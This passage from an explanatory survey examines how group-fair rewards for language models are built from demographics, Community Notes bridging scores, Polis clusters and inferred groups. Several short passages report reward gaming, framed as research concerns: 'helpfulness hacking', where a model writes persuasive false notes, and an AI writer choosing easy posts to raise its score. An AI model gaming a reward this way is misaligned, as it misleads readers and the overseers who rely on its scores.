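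Even with gaps like these, gender can be a poor predictor of what an individual wants. About 23 percent of all participants asked for warmth. If half were men, a 12.5-point gap would mean that roughly 17 percent of men and 29 percent of women asked for it, so the best guess about any man or woman is that they didn't. But group scores depend on averages, so a gap this size could affect them. If men and women differed by 12.5 points in their approval of an answer, the lower group would be about 6 points below the overall rate. By comparison, chance alone lowered the score by 18 points in the example with 12 groups of 20.

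Demographics are more useful for predicting survey answers than for predicting ratings of chatbots. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested several ways of predicting individual responses to a long-running American social survey. A simple table of each demographic group's usual answers was 58.9 percent accurate, and a statistical model was 62.2 percent accurate. Four language models that played the respondents did no better than the table. Because this comparison is with language models, it doesn't measure how much demographics improve on guessing the most common answer overall.

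People with the same demographic profile also disagree with one another. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used language models to estimate how a country's population would answer survey questions, generating several viewpoints for each demographic group. Their estimates had 8 to 26 percent less error than those of an older method that gave each broad community a single set of predictions. The two methods also built their groups differently, so the extra viewpoints may explain only part of the gain.

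Values don't reliably predict demographics either. *ExpertIVS* (2026) reports simulations of people who had answered the World Values Survey. Adding demographics to a description of someone's values made little difference when the description already covered the question, but helped when it didn't. A language model given only the values recovered the demographic answers with 39.5 percent accuracy for Kenyans and 59.2 percent for Britons. If designers grouped people by values instead of demographics, they would therefore find it hard to tell from the values alone whether a group left out, say, older women.

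### Whose opinions reward models favor

Researchers can also use self-reported demographics to check a finished reward model. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) audited seven open reward models with 493 questions from American opinion surveys. For each question, Elle had each model score every possible answer, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. A result of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means none.

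How well a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. On questions from PRISM, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. The ranking of groups from best to worst matched varied less between models. In the American survey, the seven models' rankings of the 60 groups had an average correlation of 0.67. The models matched people from the South and people with less formal education best. Agreement between the rankings was very high for income groups, at 0.91, and almost absent for citizenship, at 0.05.

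The favored groups may be surprising, since critics often expect AI models to reflect educated people's opinions. Because of the method, the ranking may partly reflect how divided each group is. A reward model whose scores are close together produces nearly even percentages, which match a divided group better than one that mostly agrees. Even so, the audit is a warning for developers who use an existing reward model in place of new ratings, because several models may lean the same way. Elle also tried describing the target group in the prompt and found no evidence that this removed the models' biases.

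Other audits keep the output fixed and change the person it concerns. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports a test of a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, that paired identical responses with two versions of a prompt differing only in a demographic detail. The model gave systematically higher scores when the prompt described someone white or male. In *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), race and gender significantly predicted the scores that reward models gave to images of people, and using those models to steer an image generator changed which people appeared in its pictures. A group-fair objective that relied on such scores would use a distorted measure of how well it served each group, even if everyone had reported their membership correctly.

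### People who don't fit the form

Many forms offer a fixed list of answers, which researchers often shorten. Before their analysis, Maurer and colleagues removed raters who preferred not to answer a demographic question or who gave more than one sexuality or religion. They also merged combinations of races to keep the number of categories manageable. These steps are ordinary in a statistical study, but in a training objective they would remove people's votes.

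Some people decline to answer survey questions. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey of public use and attitudes, left out "prefer not to say" answers about each type of language model use, which fewer than 1 percent of people chose. If 1 percent of people refused a demographic question, dropping them could hardly change an average, but under the minimum rule someone without a group has no influence. Designers could instead put everyone who refuses into one group, though its members might have nothing in common except distrust of surveys. In a survey of 2,000 people, that group would have 20 members. It could lower a score as much as a group of 1,000 could, and its approval rate would be much noisier.

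A partition also has no good place for someone with one parent from each side of a conflict. The minimum rule doesn't strictly need a partition. It can compare overlapping groups, so such a person could count in both, but overlap makes other calculations harder. The product rule no longer gives the chance that separately chosen people from different groups all approve, because the same person might represent two groups. Wu and Bodhwani also point out that designers can't recover the population's average by adding up overlapping groups in the usual way.

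More detailed questions would describe people better but make them easier to identify. They would also leave fewer people in each group, making the results noisier. Suppose a form for 120 participants asks for one of three sides, two genders, four age bands and three levels of religious observance. That makes 72 combinations, with fewer than two people in each on average. Anyone who knew a participant's age, gender and level of observance might be able to find their answers. Konya and colleagues kept participation anonymous because political opinions could put people at risk, and they published no figures for individual sides.

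### Letting people say who they are

Defenders of self-report can reply that every alternative also puts people in the wrong groups, usually without telling them. When designers guess party from clues that correlate with age, their errors can change which answer wins. A person who fills in a form knows which group they have joined and can decline to join any. In a survey that accompanied *PRISM-X*, participants viewed systems that asked for their preferences more favorably than systems that inferred them from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles. Kirk and colleagues asked about personalisation, not group scores, but the objection to silent inference applies to both.

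The same survey result is also evidence against using demographics, even self-reported ones, as a substitute for preferences. Sorensen and colleagues add a moral argument. People don't choose where they are born and can't easily change their economic circumstances, but they can reflect on their values and revise them, so it may be fairer to represent people by values they endorse. They could also read a written value profile and correct it. Because an inferred profile can expose beliefs that a person wanted to keep private, the researchers suggest that people might write their own. Sorensen and colleagues still want demographic data to check whether a system treats groups unequally.

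When people are asked directly about their values, their general statements predict their choices poorly. PRISM participants had rated how important they found qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. Chen and colleagues tried four ways of using these ratings, and none detectably improved their predictions. Comments on particular replies were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones. A form that asked about concrete features of answers might therefore group people more usefully than one that asked about abstract priorities, though none of these studies tested this.

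Self-report also depends on whoever writes the form offering the right options. The peacebuilding organisers made Palestinian citizens of Israel a separate side before the joint vote, which a participant couldn't have done by filling in the form. A blank box would let people describe themselves in their own words, but somebody would still have to sort the descriptions into groups before computing each group's approval rate.

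## What happens when one dividing line is learned from ratings?

The Community Notes algorithm infers a latent axis, a dividing line that nobody named in advance, from the ratings alone, without a list of groups or raters' descriptions of themselves. It gives every rater and every note a position on this axis. A note appears under a post on X only if raters like it more than their positions would predict. The platform adopted this method in March 2022 (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*). Before that, a majority of raters decided which notes appeared.

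### From ratings to a score

A rater marks a note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and the software records 1, 0.5 or 0. Most people rate only a tiny fraction of the notes. The algorithm, a form of matrix factorisation, fits one formula to all the ratings it has:

predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

The global mean μ is the same for every rating, and the rater intercept i(u) is high for people who rate generously. The rater factor f(u) and the note factor f(n) are positions on the latent axis, with zero in the middle. If a rater at 0.8 judges a note at 0.5, the product of the two factors adds 0.4 to the prediction. For a rater at −0.8 it subtracts 0.4, and for a rater at zero it adds nothing. The note intercept i(n) measures how far above their usual level people rate the note, after accounting for which side they are on. X uses this number as the note's score.

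Nobody supplies the positions. The software searches for the numbers that minimise

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (squared factors)

The last two terms penalize large values, which keeps the formula from fitting chance patterns in a handful of ratings. If two people keep giving opposite ratings to the same notes, opposite factors reduce the errors and add only a small penalty, so the two people end up on opposite sides. Which side gets the positive numbers is arbitrary, and researchers have to work out afterwards what the line stands for. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters. X repeats the calculation every hour.

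A note qualifies if its intercept reaches 0.40 and its factor lies between −0.5 and 0.5. It must also pass other tests, such as a minimum surplus of Helpful over Not Helpful ratings.

### A worked example

Suppose that every rater's usual level, μ + i(u), is 0.2, that left-wing raters have a factor of +1 and right-wing raters −1, and that 20 people rate a note. Laprevotte calculates that the way X scales the intercept penalty makes it equivalent to about nine extra ratings that pull the score toward zero. The factor penalty is a fifth as heavy, so about 1.8 if X scales it the same way. The note's two numbers are then the ones that minimise

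sum of (rating − 0.2 − i(n) − f(u) × f(n))² + 9 × i(n)² + 1.8 × f(n)²

| Helpful ratings, left | Helpful ratings, right | Score i(n) | Factor f(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | no raters | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 15 of 15 | 1 of 5 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 12 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

Everyone who rated the first two notes found them helpful, but only the note with support from both sides qualifies. When all the raters are on the left, the ratings can't distinguish a good note from one that is just left-wing, because a higher intercept and a higher factor would explain them equally well. The penalties therefore determine the split. Because the penalty on the intercept is five times the penalty on the factor, five-sixths of the support goes into the factor. Even with a million left-wing supporters, this note's score would not exceed 0.13. With ten supporters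 on each side, raising the factor would improve the prediction for one side and worsen it for the other, so all the support goes into the intercept.

A low score can therefore mean that the other side hasn't voted yet. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of seven months of data by the think tank R Street, describes a separate filter that holds back notes with sharply one-sided early ratings. The study points out that this filter can stop a note simply because nobody on the other side has reviewed it.

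In the last two rows, 16 of the same 20 people rated each note Helpful, so a majority rule would treat the notes alike. If twice as many people rated both notes in the same proportions, the score of the note with balanced support would rise to 0.46 and it would qualify, while the other note's score would rise only to 0.32. With more ratings, that score would get closer to 0.40 but never reach it.

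With plenty of ratings from each side, the score in this example approaches

½ × (left's approval rate + right's approval rate) − 0.2

This counts the two sides equally however many raters each has, but it differs from both the minimum rule and the product rule. A note approved by 100 percent of the left and 20 percent of the right would tie with one approved by 60 percent of each side, while both of those rules would favour the second note. Only the limit on the factor could break the tie, and it wouldn't here because the more divisive note has a factor of 0.4. The algorithm corrects well for one side having more raters, but it allows a fair amount of disagreement between the sides.

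The intercept penalty also makes notes wait. If ratings average r above the level that the rest of the formula predicts, then after k ratings the score is roughly

r × k / (k + 9)

A note at r = 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and a note at r = 0.5 needs 36. Laprevotte found 529,847 notes that met every requirement of the main model except the score. About a third of them would have qualified with enough further ratings like the ones they already had. Among those at least 180 days old, 44 percent received no ratings from established raters after their first day.

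### What designers still choose

X's designers don't name the groups, but they decide how many axes the algorithm may look for. They allow one, "to avoid overfitting", and expect to add more as the data grow. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) tested this decision by hiding 2 percent of 55.7 million ratings and predicting them with different numbers of axes. The typical error fell from 0.377 with no axis to 0.309 with one and 0.290 with two, but a third axis barely lowered it further, to 0.289. They interpret the second axis as trust in institutions, and a single axis can miss disagreements along that divide.

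They also shuffled the ratings at random and fitted two axes to the result. The second axis accounted for half the variation in the notes' factors even though it predicted nothing, so designers who fit two axes will get two whether or not people are divided that way. Even if the second axis is real, designers still have to decide how to use it. Andreou and Sirivianos note that requiring agreement across both axes would be stricter than the present rule, while accepting agreement across either would be looser.

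Designers also choose the penalties and the thresholds. If X had penalised factors five times as heavily as intercepts, instead of the reverse, most of the support for the note with 20 left-wing fans would have counted towards its score. Sources differ on how heavy the penalties are. Andreou and Sirivianos describe X's code as adding up the errors without rescaling, which would make the intercept penalty equivalent to 0.15 of a rating instead of nine ratings. In that case, the four notes in the table would keep the same order, but the one with balanced 80 percent support would qualify with 20 ratings.

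For some purposes X divides the axis into groups, but learning the axis from data doesn't determine where to divide it. X added a rule, documented in Community Notes (2025), that splits raters at zero and marks a note Not Helpful if at least three raters on each side have judged it and both sides rated it poorly enough. A model that predicts which notes will lose their Helpful status sorts raters into three bands, with the neutral band between −0.3 and 0.3. Researchers who studied AI-written notes set the neutral band from −0.15 to 0.15.

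The number of groups that appear also depends on how many ratings a person must have to be included. In their refit, Andreou and Sirivianos kept only notes with at least five ratings and raters with at least ten. They found a single cluster around the middle of the axis among all those raters, but two camps among people with 50 or more ratings. The penalty explains the difference, because it pulls people with few ratings toward zero. A rater can look neutral because they have moderate views or because the algorithm has little data about them, and the factor alone isn't enough to tell which.

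Frequent raters probably have the most influence on what the dividing line represents, because they supply most of the data. Andreou and Sirivianos measured the concentration of ratings at 0.718 on a scale from 0, where everyone rates equally often, to 1, where one person gives every rating. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that the most active contributors are much more politically polarised than contributors in general. A platform with the same users but a cap on ratings per person might learn a different line.

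X could also weight raters by skill. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) object that once the formula has accounted for ideology, every rater has equal influence on a note's score, and they propose adding a measure of each rater's quality. X's main model uses a cruder method. It fits the formula once, keeps only raters with a record of recognising notes that succeed across viewpoints, and fits it again. This filtering may encourage people to vote for the verdict they expect.

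### How X has changed the system

X has used the same formula since 2022 but now runs several versions of it. The Core model covers places where the program is well established, the Expansion model also includes newer ones, and topic models use only the ratings on one subject. All share the same basic design, but a rater can have a different position in each. Andreou and Sirivianos also list models for particular groups of users and confirm that every model in the 2026 system still uses a single axis.

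According to Community Notes, every note that qualifies waits at least 30 minutes for more ratings, and one that seems likely to lose its status can wait up to 180 minutes. In March 2025 X expanded the model that predicts this loss to also use ratings of other notes on the same post and sudden bursts of ratings. A note's status becomes permanent when the note is two weeks old. In late 2025 X introduced a second kind of scorer, the Gaussian model, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the Core model has assessed them. Community Notes has also announced a check against coordinated voting that uses ratings from randomly sampled raters.

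These additions make the publication decision harder to reproduce from the formula alone, but the intercept still largely determines which notes are published. When Andreou and Sirivianos checked an earlier version of their refit against X's decisions, a randomly chosen published note had a higher intercept than a randomly chosen rejected one 99.3 percent of the time.

### Does the line follow politics?

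The algorithm would find a dividing line even if people mostly disagreed about something other than politics, such as grammar. To find out what the line represents in practice, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed all 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings that X had released by March 2025 (*Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, 2025). They compared the notes' positions on this line with separate estimates of the politics of X accounts in 13 countries. They chose accounts that followed members of parliament and used the national language, and placed them on two scales, one from left to right and one from favourable to hostile toward elites.

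The researchers then tested how well an account's position on its country's main political divide predicted whether notes about its posts had mostly positive or mostly negative factors. They measured this with the area under the curve (AUC). If you pick one account of each kind, the AUC is the chance that their political positions put the two in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The AUC averaged 0.81 across the 13 countries, ranging from 0.73 in Israel to 0.85 in Poland.

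So the axis mostly tracks national politics, although the algorithm was given no information about parties. In Japan and Brazil it also followed attitudes toward elites and institutions, so the divide isn't always left against right. Andreou and Sirivianos suggest that one would expect this if a single axis had to represent two separate disagreements.

An AUC of 0.81 still means that about one pair in five comes out in the wrong order. The test is also indirect, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had political estimates for the people whose posts attracted notes but not for the raters, about whom X provides no political or demographic information. Their results show that the line as a whole is political, but not that the algorithm puts any particular rater on the correct side. A rater who suspects a mistake has no form on which to correct it.

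When the dividing line is political, notes on political topics are predictably less likely to appear. About 12 percent of the notes that call a post misleading ever appear on X. For American notes about scams the figure is 39.0 percent, but for those about candidates and parties it is 6.0 percent. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that X also displayed election notes less often than others around elections in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data from 2026, the figures were 27.2 percent for scams and fraud, 7.4 percent for elections and 6.7 percent for immigration.

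We can't tell from these percentages how many of the missing notes deserved to appear. People may write worse notes about politicians than about scams. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could also study only posts that were still online, and people are more likely to delete a post after a note appears under it, so the true display rates may have been somewhat higher. But accurate notes do sometimes fail to appear. In June 2026 a rumour spread that a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles had received none of 24,000 votes. DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that X showed none of the fifty notes written to correct this obviously false claim.

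Bouchaud and Ramaciotti think X decides how much polarising content goes without a note, since it sets the thresholds and penalties. That seems right, but lowering them would also let through more notes that only one side accepts, and keeping those out was the reason for replacing the majority vote.

### Turning the score into a reward

A language model can write hundreds of drafts during training, far more than volunteers could rate, so Li and colleagues propose using their reward model's predictions in place of real ratings. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback (RLCF), the reward is the note intercept calculated from those predictions.

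Li and colleagues prefer this to a reward model that predicts the final score directly. With this approach, developers could also see which raters a draft is predicted to please and check those predictions against real votes.

A lot depends on which raters they simulate. Take the worked example again, with a simulated panel of ten raters from each side. A draft that everyone on the left and nobody on the right likes gets a score of 0.21. So does a draft that half of each side likes. When the panel's factors add up to zero, the note's factor drops out of the calculation of the intercept, which becomes the average rating above the baseline, multiplied by a constant:

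i(n) = sum of (rating − 0.2) / (20 + 9)

Training on that reward would amount to ordinary pooled training with a politically balanced sample. On X, the intercept is useful largely because it corrects for a political imbalance among raters, which a balanced panel doesn't have. Developers who wanted to reward bridging would have to add something, such as a penalty for a large factor or the minimum rule applied to the two sides' predicted ratings. The publication limit of 0.5 wouldn't exclude the one-sided draft, which has a factor of 0.46. The proposal doesn't specify the panel's composition.

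Li and colleagues worry more about "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write persuasive, apparently neutral notes with false content. Raters judge whether a note is helpful, and a polished note can seem helpful and still be wrong. Better models could make this worse by assembling convincing evidence for almost any claim. A bridging score offers little protection. It filters out notes on which the two sides disagree, but a false note that fools both sides equally well gets a high intercept.

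One remedy they suggest is to help the raters. One AI system could look for misused sources and gaps in a note's argument, another could defend the note, and a person would decide between them. They insist that only humans should rate the notes that reach X. This limits the damage from a bad reward model, but it doesn't help if people make the same mistakes the reward model learned from them.

They expect a model that only maximises the score to write bland drafts, so they suggest also rewarding drafts that are new in style, framing or research. It is unclear how large that bonus should be, since a draft can be original but less helpful.

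An AI writer's choice of posts may matter as much as its style. One option Li and colleagues list is to prioritize posts where a note has a good chance of passing the bridging algorithm. A writer that followed this advice closely would learn to correct scams and avoid posts about elections, on which X displays far fewer notes. Its average score would rise even if its writing didn't improve.

### How AI-written notes fare with different raters

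In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested an AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Their system searched the web and X, then wrote a note if it decided it had enough evidence. X labelled these notes as AI-written. The study shows how real raters along the axis respond to such notes, but it didn't test RLCF, since the system relied on prompts and search tools. The system wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

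They sorted raters into left, neutral and right by their factors. One of their statistical models, which allows for differences between individual notes and raters, gives these average ratings on the scale from 0 to 1:

| Raters | Human notes | AI notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.754 | 0.849 | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.785 | 0.883 | 0.098 |
| Right | 0.726 | 0.738 | 0.012 |

Li and Bakker conclude that the AI notes did better across the political spectrum. All three group averages are higher, but the improvement on the right is tiny, and the gap between left and right is about four times as wide for the AI notes (0.111 against 0.028). Averaging the three groups gives the AI writer a gain of 0.07, while the minimum rule, which here depends only on the right's average, gives it 0.01.

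A second version of the analysis uses each rater's exact position instead of three bands. It estimates the AI notes' advantage as

0.104 − 0.087 × f(u) − 0.190 × f(u)²

The AI notes' estimated advantage over human notes falls to zero at a factor of about 0.55 on the right and about −1.0 on the left, and beyond those points human notes have the estimated advantage. A curve like this is least reliable at its ends, and some people may be in the middle only because they have rated few notes. Still, the AI writer seems to have pleased the centre and the left much more than the far right, and a developer who saw only the overall average would miss this.

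The ratings didn't lead to more published notes. X displayed 13.1 percent of the AI notes and 18.0 percent of the human ones. Timing explains at least part of this. X let AI writers work on a post only after enough users had flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came before the AI note. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. Under the intercept penalty, a note whose ratings average 0.5 above the predicted level scores 0.36 after 22 ratings and 0.43 after 51, so it would miss the threshold with 22 ratings and pass it with 51.

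To make a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. The AI notes also crossed the publication threshold slightly more often (2.4 percent compared with 1.9 percent), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

R Street got a much more favourable result for AI. Between September 2025 and March 2026, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, and X displayed 18.0 percent of them, compared with 8.9 percent of human notes. For notes on politics, the figures were 15.8 and 5.7 percent. But R Street compared all notes, not just notes on the same posts. AI accounts can write notes only on posts where users have asked for one, and those notes can only say that the post is misleading. About 18 percent of human notes defended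 the post. The AI accounts' higher rate may therefore reflect easier posts rather than better writing. Li and Bakker's comparison controls for differences between posts and finds a smaller advantage.

In their comments, raters in Li and Bakker's test were more likely to credit AI notes with neutral language and good sources. The advantage was larger for posts about health and conspiracy theories, and small or absent for posts about AI-generated content. Neither study measured how often the notes were accurate, so their results can't settle the worry about persuasive errors.

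### Training on community feedback so far

RLCF began as a proposal, and Li and colleagues reported no model trained with it. Some later systems use parts of the idea. Laprevotte describes work by De and colleagues in which a language model merges existing notes into a "supernote" and a trained helpfulness model scores the candidate drafts. The system uses the predicted scores to select a finished draft, not to change the model that wrote it.

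X now gives the developers of its best-performing AI writers feedback on how people rated earlier notes, so they can improve the writers. The Engadget article *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* reports that X has also begun testing notes that an AI drafts and contributors then rate and refine. In both cases, community ratings can influence later text without anyone computing an intercept as a training reward.

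The AI writer behind about half of the notes that X showed broadly in June 2026 comes closer, because part of it had extra training on Community Notes data. That training may have taught it to imitate successful notes, or it may have used a bridging reward. Imitation would carry over the style and choice of subjects in notes that people have already approved. A bridging reward would also push the model toward whatever the simulated raters were predicted to like, including their mistakes.

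AI writers also affect the axis. In November, Mantzarlis (2025) reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that one AI writer had submitted 1,143 notes since the start of September, more than twice as many as any other contributor. According to R Street, AI accounts were writing 12.7 percent of all new notes by March 2026. X estimates raters' positions on the axis from their votes on human and AI notes together. If AI writers concentrate on subjects where the two sides agree, those votes will contain less information about where the sides differ, and new raters will be harder for the algorithm to place.

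## What happens when clusters are learned from votes?

Community Notes places raters along a line, while Polis, an online discussion platform, sorts people into clusters of participants who voted alike. Nobody names the clusters in advance. Anthropic used Polis in 2023 to choose principles for training a language model. Other training methods infer clusters from the same comparisons they use to fit reward models.

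### How Polis forms clusters

Participants write short statements and vote on one another's. The software described in *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, using 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Hardly anyone votes on everything, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements, a cut-off that Small and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary".

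Principal component analysis then turns the table into a two-dimensional map. It finds the weighted sum of votes that varies most from person to person, and each person's sum becomes their horizontal position. The vertical position comes from a second weighted sum, chosen to capture as much of the remaining variation as possible. People who vote alike end up close together.

To divide the map, Polis uses an algorithm called K-means. It places K centers on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each center to the average position of its people, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Polis tries every K from 2 to 5 and prefers the one with the highest average silhouette coefficient, which for one person is

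(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

where a is the person's average distance from the other members of their own cluster and b is their average distance from the members of the nearest other cluster. A value close to 1 means that the clusters are compact and far apart. Since Polis never tries K = 1, it reports at least two clusters even when people mostly agree.

The last step estimates each cluster's approval rate for each statement:

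approval rate = (1 + agree votes in the cluster) / (2 + all votes in the cluster)

The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme rate. If two members voted and both agreed, the rate is 75 percent instead of 100, and if nobody voted, it is 50 percent. The rate counts only real votes, not the averages used to draw the map. The product rule then multiplies the clusters' rates, and Small and colleagues call the result "group-aware consensus".

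### What the missing votes do

In this simplified example, six people vote on four statements, and the seven-vote minimum doesn't apply. Parentheses mark the gaps the software filled, all with zeros because the other people's votes cancel out.

| Person | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Statement 4 | Horizontal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2.00 |
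| Eve | 1 | (0) | (0) | (0) | 0.55 |
| Fay | −1 | (0) | (0) | (0) | −0.55 |
| Cal and Dee | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −2.00 |

Eve's only vote matches Ana's, but Eve lands about a quarter as far from the middle, much as infrequent raters on Community Notes can look neutral. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each person's position by

√(number of statements / number the person voted on)

For Eve that is √(4/1) = 2, which moves her to 1.10, still only a little more than halfway to Ana.

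In a conversation with 98 statements, someone who voted on seven gets a correction factor of 3.7. If every statement had equal weight, this would move a committed supporter of one side from 7 percent of the way out to 27 percent. Small and colleagues tried leaving out the square root, which would put that person all the way out, but found that this relied too heavily on people's first few votes. They also disclosed a bug that counted statements removed by moderators as if everyone had voted on them. In heavily moderated conversations, the bug nearly cancelled the correction.

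### What the number of clusters does

Suppose 40 people discuss a city's streets. Cyclists and bus passengers are near each other on the map, and drivers are far from both, so two clusters fit about as well as three.

| Group | Agree with statement S | Agree with statement T |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 16 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Cyclists | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Bus passengers | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

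| Clusters | Score of S | Score of T | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two (cyclists and bus passengers together) | 0.49 | 0.46 | S |
| Three | 0.24 | 0.30 | T |

With two clusters, the cyclists' unanimous support makes up for the bus passengers' objections. With three, the bus passengers' low approval rate is a separate factor in the multiplication, and T wins on the same votes. Adding clusters also lowers scores. A statement with 80 percent approval in every cluster scores 0.64 with two clusters and 0.33 with five, so a fixed pass mark would become harder to reach.

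The preferred number of groups, K, can change as votes come in, especially early in a conversation. Polis switches only after a new value has scored best at least four times in a row. This keeps the display steady, but it doesn't show that the new number is right. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, accepts in *Opinion Groups* that there is no one "right way" to detect such groups. It describes K-means as old and very limited in the patterns it can find, but predictable and easy to interpret.

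### Naming the clusters

For each cluster, Polis lists the statements that set it apart, which it picks mainly by comparing how likely the cluster's members are to cast a given vote with how likely everyone else is. Polis doesn't name the clusters, so people read the list and decide what each cluster stands for.

In 2015, for example, organisers in Taiwan used Polis to discuss whether and how Uber should operate there. Nearly 2,000 people took part, and 1,238 people and 98 statements remained after moderation and the seven-vote cut-off. The software found two clusters, which Small and colleagues call pro-Uber and anti-Uber. The names fit the horizontal direction of the map, which captured 22 percent of the variation in votes. The vertical direction captured 6.2 percent and mostly reflected attitudes toward regulation, which were largely unrelated to attitudes toward Uber. The map left out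 the other 72 percent, so two people in the same cluster could still disagree about a lot.

Agreement also depended on wording. The anti-Uber cluster tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but its members didn't dispute that taxi service could improve. A language model trained on such scores could raise them by softening its wording without changing its position.

### Collective Constitutional AI

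Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used Polis in 2023 to collect principles for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues believe the result was the first language model fine-tuned on principles gathered from the public (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The 1,002 participants were American adults chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company couldn't match them by race. The organisers also screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because earlier trials without that filter had produced poor data.

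Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. The votes could have filled at most 14 percent of the table for those statements, so the map depended heavily on averages. If the software still had the bug that Small and colleagues disclosed, it would have mattered here too, since moderators removed three-quarters of the statements.

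Polis found two clusters, which the researchers call Group A and Group B. In their figure, the groups have 708 and 386 members, 92 more in total than the reported sample. The split probably wasn't deep. On the median statement, the overall vote favored one side by about 75 percentage points, and the median product score was 0.70.

The researchers ranked the statements by product score and worked down the list until they had 95 separate ideas. That number came from the constitution (a written list of principles) that Anthropic already used for its Claude models, not from the participants' votes. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, which a statement could reach with 85 percent approval in both clusters, or with 100 percent in one and 73 percent in the other.

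Staff then merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In the training method, Constitutional AI, a language model uses one of these instructions to choose between two responses, and these choices help train the reward model. Human comparisons still supplied the data on helpfulness.

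The researchers didn't use the clusters after choosing the principles. A principle that scored 0.96 got no more weight than one that scored 0.73, although Huang and colleagues mention weighting as an alternative. Training also didn't reward the model for giving answers that both clusters would like. Bridging applied only to the choice of rules, and a rule that both clusters accept can still produce answers that one of them dislikes. For instance, both clusters might want the AI to be unbiased but disagree about which answers are unbiased.

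For comparison, the researchers trained a second model in the same way on Anthropic's own constitution. The two documents shared about half their concepts, and the public one placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The models performed about equally on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, but the public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. On political survey questions, its answers matched those of every ideological group less well, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to answer more often.

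Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. On a second scale the models differed by 22 points, which means raters chose one of them about 53 percent of the time. This scale is harmlessness in the paper's text but harmfulness in its table, so it is hard to tell which model did better. The raters came from a paid platform rather than from the original participants, so the study doesn't show whether members of both clusters approved of the finished model.

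Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how closely the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, reports that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow a specific principle. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule, which seems only partly right. A statement that everyone in Group A supported and everyone in Group B opposed would have had 65 percent support overall but a score close to zero. The objection does apply within each cluster, where more than a quarter of the members could fail to support a principle that still entered the constitution.

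### Inferring groups from preference data

The reward data for most language models consists of comparisons between answers, not votes on statements. Chakraborty and colleagues' method, which trains a model to raise the lowest group reward, can infer groups from such comparisons. It starts with a chosen number of reward models. It assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their recorded choices, then refits each reward model using only the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

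Suppose a person made four choices, and one reward model gave each of them a 70 percent probability while another gave each 40 percent. The method multiplies these probabilities:

0.7⁴ = 0.24 and 0.4⁴ = 0.026

The person therefore joins the first model's group, and their four choices will help refit that model. Two people can end up in the same group without seeing any of the same prompts.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on groups they had built, using a sentiment classifier, a length rule and GPT-4 in place of human annotators. In the larger experiments, each training set had 60 simulated users, 30 from each of two groups, and the researchers set the algorithm to look for two groups. By the fourth round, it had assigned every user to the correct group. This shows that the method works when clear groups exist and the designers know how many there are, but real raters may not form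 clear groups, and designers may not know how many to look for.

The table gives the trained models' win rates against the starting model, judged by each group's standards:

| Test | Inferred groups | Pooled, equal groups | Pooled, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% and 60.0% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 55.1% and 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.5% and 56.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.0% and 46.0% |
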